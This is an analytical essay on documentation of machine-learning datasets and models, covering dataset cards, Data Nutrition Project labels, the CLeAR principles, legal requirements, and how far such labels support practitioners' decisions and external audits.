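The first step needs a publisher who knows the relevant facts, has time to write them down and will admit the unflattering ones. Often, publishers write nothing. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022, or 28%, had a dataset card (the site's description page) with any text on it. That count is old and the site is now much larger, but *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) cites research with a similar pattern, in which the most popular datasets generally had a card with content and the vast majority of the others did not. Publishers also wrote much less about social and ethical matters than about the structure of the data.

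In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with evidence about how people use them, with some overlap between the two. They report that organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client demands it, and that practitioners expect it to count for less than product work when they seek promotion. The people who write it often don't benefit from it, and under time pressure they leave questions blank or paste in text about a different system. At one organisation, practitioners understood that racial identity is complicated, but the organisation still recorded race in mutually exclusive categories because business demands largely decided what went into the documentation. Winecoff and Bogen also think it plausible that practitioners worry about lawsuits or bad publicity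 if outsiders see a written admission of possible harm, though they offer no direct evidence for this.

To counter weak incentives, Chmielinski and colleagues argue in the CLeAR report that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. They also want developers to write it as they work, because people forget details and late repairs cost more. A mandate would help more with publishers who never get round to documentation than with those who prefer not to disclose problems, since a publisher can fill in every field of a form and still be evasive. Chmielinski and colleagues list how to encourage companies to disclose shortcomings as an open question. They would also let owners withhold trade secrets and personal information within limits set by regulations, but a company could stretch that exception to cover an embarrassing fact.

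Existing laws require some documentation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers their training data, and providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, though these duties take effect in stages. According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, California requires AI developers to describe the general composition, provenance and processing of their training data when they release a model, and Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, calls for data cards with high-risk models. They found no concrete federal guidelines on which format to use and no federal oversight to ensure compliance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a draft of a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology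 calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the nonprofit criticised the draft for excluding whole systems, because many serious risks arise from how components interact. The Data Nutrition Project took part in a European programme on dataset standards in 2022, but there is no evidence that it influenced any of these rules.

### Making documentation usable

Documented facts have to reach someone who can understand and use them. Chmielinski and colleagues want the documentation of datasets, models and AI systems to be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, which they abbreviate as CLeAR. They acknowledge that each quality has drawbacks.

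| Principle | Meaning | A trade-off | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Follows a consistent format, so that readers can compare datasets, models or systems | Leaves less room for details peculiar to one dataset | Dataset Nutrition Labels put the same questions to everyone, including some that don't matter for a given dataset. IBM's FactSheets allow custom questions but are harder to compare. |
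| Legible | Makes sense to its intended audience | Loses technical depth | Meta's System Cards explain systems such as the Instagram feed to the public but omit how the company built and trained the models. |
| Actionable | Has enough practical detail to support a decision | May expose private data or trade secrets | The Sovereign Bodies Institute publishes only a data dictionary for its database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. |
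| Robust | Stays up to date | Takes staff time away from other work | Hugging Face found that the most useful sections about a model, on bias, risks and limitations, were also the hardest to write. |

Whether documentation is legible or actionable depends on the reader. A data scientist may want performance figures, a compliance officer may look for the licence and the data's provenance, and a person affected by the system may want to know whether it treats people like them fairly. Chmielinski and colleagues suggest separate versions for different audiences, or a short summary with technical detail underneath. The second label's Overview pane already serves as such a summary, though its main audience is practitioners.

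Simplifying the text may not be enough. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which non-technical practitioners used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not identify the model's basic purpose. They also report that many AI practitioners only skim documentation before arranging a meeting to ask questions. That works inside a company, but a practitioner who has found a dataset on the internet may have nobody to ask, so any gap or confusing phrase in its label is likely to go unresolved.

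Comparability may also help practitioners more than auditors. An auditor investigating a particular failure may need an unusual detail that a standard form had no field for, such as a change of camera halfway through data collection.

### Whether practitioners change course

A practitioner who reads a warning still has to act on it, and hardly anyone has tested whether documentation makes this more likely. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, pointed out that nobody yet knew how engineers would use the remedies researchers were proposing for ethical problems in training data. She studied "ethical sensitivity", the tendency to notice, analyse and act on the socially important aspects of one's work.

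Winecoff and Bogen report that in Boyd's 2021 laboratory study, practitioners with access to documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them. Both groups struggled to come up with a concrete plan.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it supports only part of the path from documentation to action. Documentation seems to help practitioners notice problems at the right moment, which matters because nobody prompts them to think about ethics as they work. It did not reliably lead them to act. The second label might do better here because many of its alerts include a mitigation, so practitioners don't have to devise their own. But Boyd tested datasheets, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with the Data Nutrition Project's labels.

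This lack of testing is common in the field. Winecoff and Bogen class the first and second label papers as "feasibility analysis", meaning that the authors showed they could make a dataset label but did not formally evaluate it with practitioners. They list no evaluation for the CLeAR framework. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) covers 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools, most of which focus on whether a tool is easy to use and neglect whether it changes how people develop AI.

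Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, after reviewing 59 publications on dataset documentation. Of these, 51 proposed tools and eight studied tools in practice. The review identifies four obstacles to adoption:

- **Disagreement about the purpose.** Some designers want publishers to reflect on their choices, some want users to scrutinise the data, and others want to repair disorganised collections of datasets.
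- **Little contact with users.** Of the 51 proposals, 30 did not mention involving the people who would use or be affected by the tool. Only two described both gathering such people's views and building them into the design.
- **Unacknowledged work.** Completing one FactSheets template can take six to 24 hours. Some tools also ask for information that only another department holds, or for ethical judgements that technical staff have no training to make.
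- **Vague plans for integration.** Designers tend to assume that somebody else will later fit the tool into an organisation's routines.

The first label belongs to the group of tools meant for scrutiny. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues quote the claim by Holland, Joseph and their co-authors that a data specialist "may discard a problematic dataset or work to improve its viability". They found that the papers proposing tools of this type gave no evidence that their designs made analysing a dataset easier, quicker or more effective. They covered only public material in English, so they could have missed evidence that companies keep private. The second label partly avoids the second obstacle, because users' complaints prompted its redesign.

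Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop designing new tools for a while and study how institutions could support documentation. In the CLeAR report, Chmielinski and colleagues also say that documentation requirements will probably fail without extra resources, executive support and a place in existing workflows. The two groups disagree about how much a set of principles can achieve before those things exist.

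### Auditing a dataset through its label

Li and colleagues say the label lets users "audit datasets without needing direct access to the raw data". They present this mainly as a convenience, because preparing raw data takes time and often requires expertise. The claim is reasonable if "audit" means a quick check of whether a dataset suits a purpose. For example, a practitioner can learn from the SLICE-3D label, without opening any images, that the dataset has no record of skin tone.

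A strict audit has to establish whether statements are true, but a label is somebody's account of the data. If a publisher wrote that a collection contained no duplicate images, an auditor who had only the label could not check the claim. The first label's statistics were somewhat better evidence because software calculated them from the data, though readers still had to trust whoever ran the software. The project's move to written information made labels more useful to practitioners but probably less useful as independent evidence.

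A label can still support an audit of the people who used the data. Suppose a company trained a skin-cancer app on SLICE-3D and marketed it to people with dark skin. The label advises against this, so an auditor could show, without the images, that the company had ignored a public warning. But the auditor would have to learn which dataset the company had used from the company or the model's documentation, because a dataset's label can't provide that information.

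Auditors' accounts suggest where labels might help. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations in North America and Europe and catalogued 390 audit tools (435 in a later version). Many interviewees had trouble getting data that the audited company had not selected or altered. They reported that companies often left out or only partly disclosed how they had sampled the data, where it came from and why they had made particular design choices, much of which labels are supposed to record.

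One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. Good documentation could save much of that time, but only for an auditor who also has the tables. This suggests a more modest role for labels than Li and colleagues' phrase implies, which is helping auditors understand the raw data when they can get it. Without the data, an auditor depends on the company's goodwill. An interviewee from a civil society group complained that the people who get access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

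The Data Nutrition Project took up auditing directly in 2023, with two grants. One, from the Mozilla Foundation, paid for a closed-door meeting of experts on AI auditing. In a passage from its account of the meeting that appears in InterAccess' *How to Make AI Audits Societal, Not Just Technical*, Mozilla criticises many audit proposals as largely technical. A technical review that lacks social context and knowledge of the field may produce results that differ from the model's performance in the world. For instance, a triage model might distinguish malignant from benign lesions well in a test and still do harm if a short-staffed clinic used it to turn patients away. The second label's use cases record some of this context, so an auditor can compare the uses that the label's makers had in mind with what people actually do.

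The other grant, from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, was for an independent audit framework for AI in medicine. The Data Nutrition Project planned to develop it with Veronica Rotemberg, the dermatologist who worked on the skin-image labels. Medicine is a sensible place to start because the project already knew some of the data and the possible harms are serious. As with the SLICE-3D label, though, Rotemberg's ties to the ISIC collections would make her a poor choice to audit models trained on them.

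### From findings to consequences

Chmielinski and colleagues concede that documentation is "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability in complex technological systems. It is plainly not sufficient, but it is necessary for only some kinds of accountability. Ojewale and colleagues mention early audits of facial recognition and criminal risk assessment in which journalists, academics and campaigners worked from outside and sometimes got companies to change their systems. One journalist told them that inside access can be "a trap", because it gives a narrow view, whereas a system's outputs show its effect on people's lives.

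Without a label, outsiders can therefore still discover a harm, but finding out why it happened and who is responsible is harder. If a model performs badly on dark skin, its outputs don't show whether the developer lacked suitable images, ignored a warning or never looked. Winecoff and Bogen similarly argue that someone auditing an organisation's procedures needs a written record, because analysing the finished system cannot reveal how the organisation made its decisions.

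Even a well-supported audit finding may not lead to change. Ojewale and colleagues counted more than 180 tools for setting and managing standards, a category that includes documentation templates, and more than 110 for measuring how systems perform. Only about a dozen helped people campaign for change after an audit, and two helped auditors communicate their results. In an earlier survey they cite, over 65% of audit practitioners said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Better labels would add to the evidence, which auditors already have many tools to produce, but would do little about the lack of tools and commitments for acting on it.

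Companies can also resist audits. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. It first suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order had forced it to do so, but backed down from that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate. Several auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed feared legal action for collecting data from platforms without permission. A legal duty to publish documentation would remove some of this risk, because auditors would have to collect less themselves.

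In the CLeAR report, Chmielinski and colleagues suggest that when documentation is missing or misleading, or reveals a fault, an organisation could hand decisions back to human reviewers or take the system offline until it has dealt with the problem. Both remedies cost money, and a practitioner who spots the fault usually lacks the authority to order either. Chmielinski and colleagues therefore call on policymakers to establish accountability structures that go beyond documentation.
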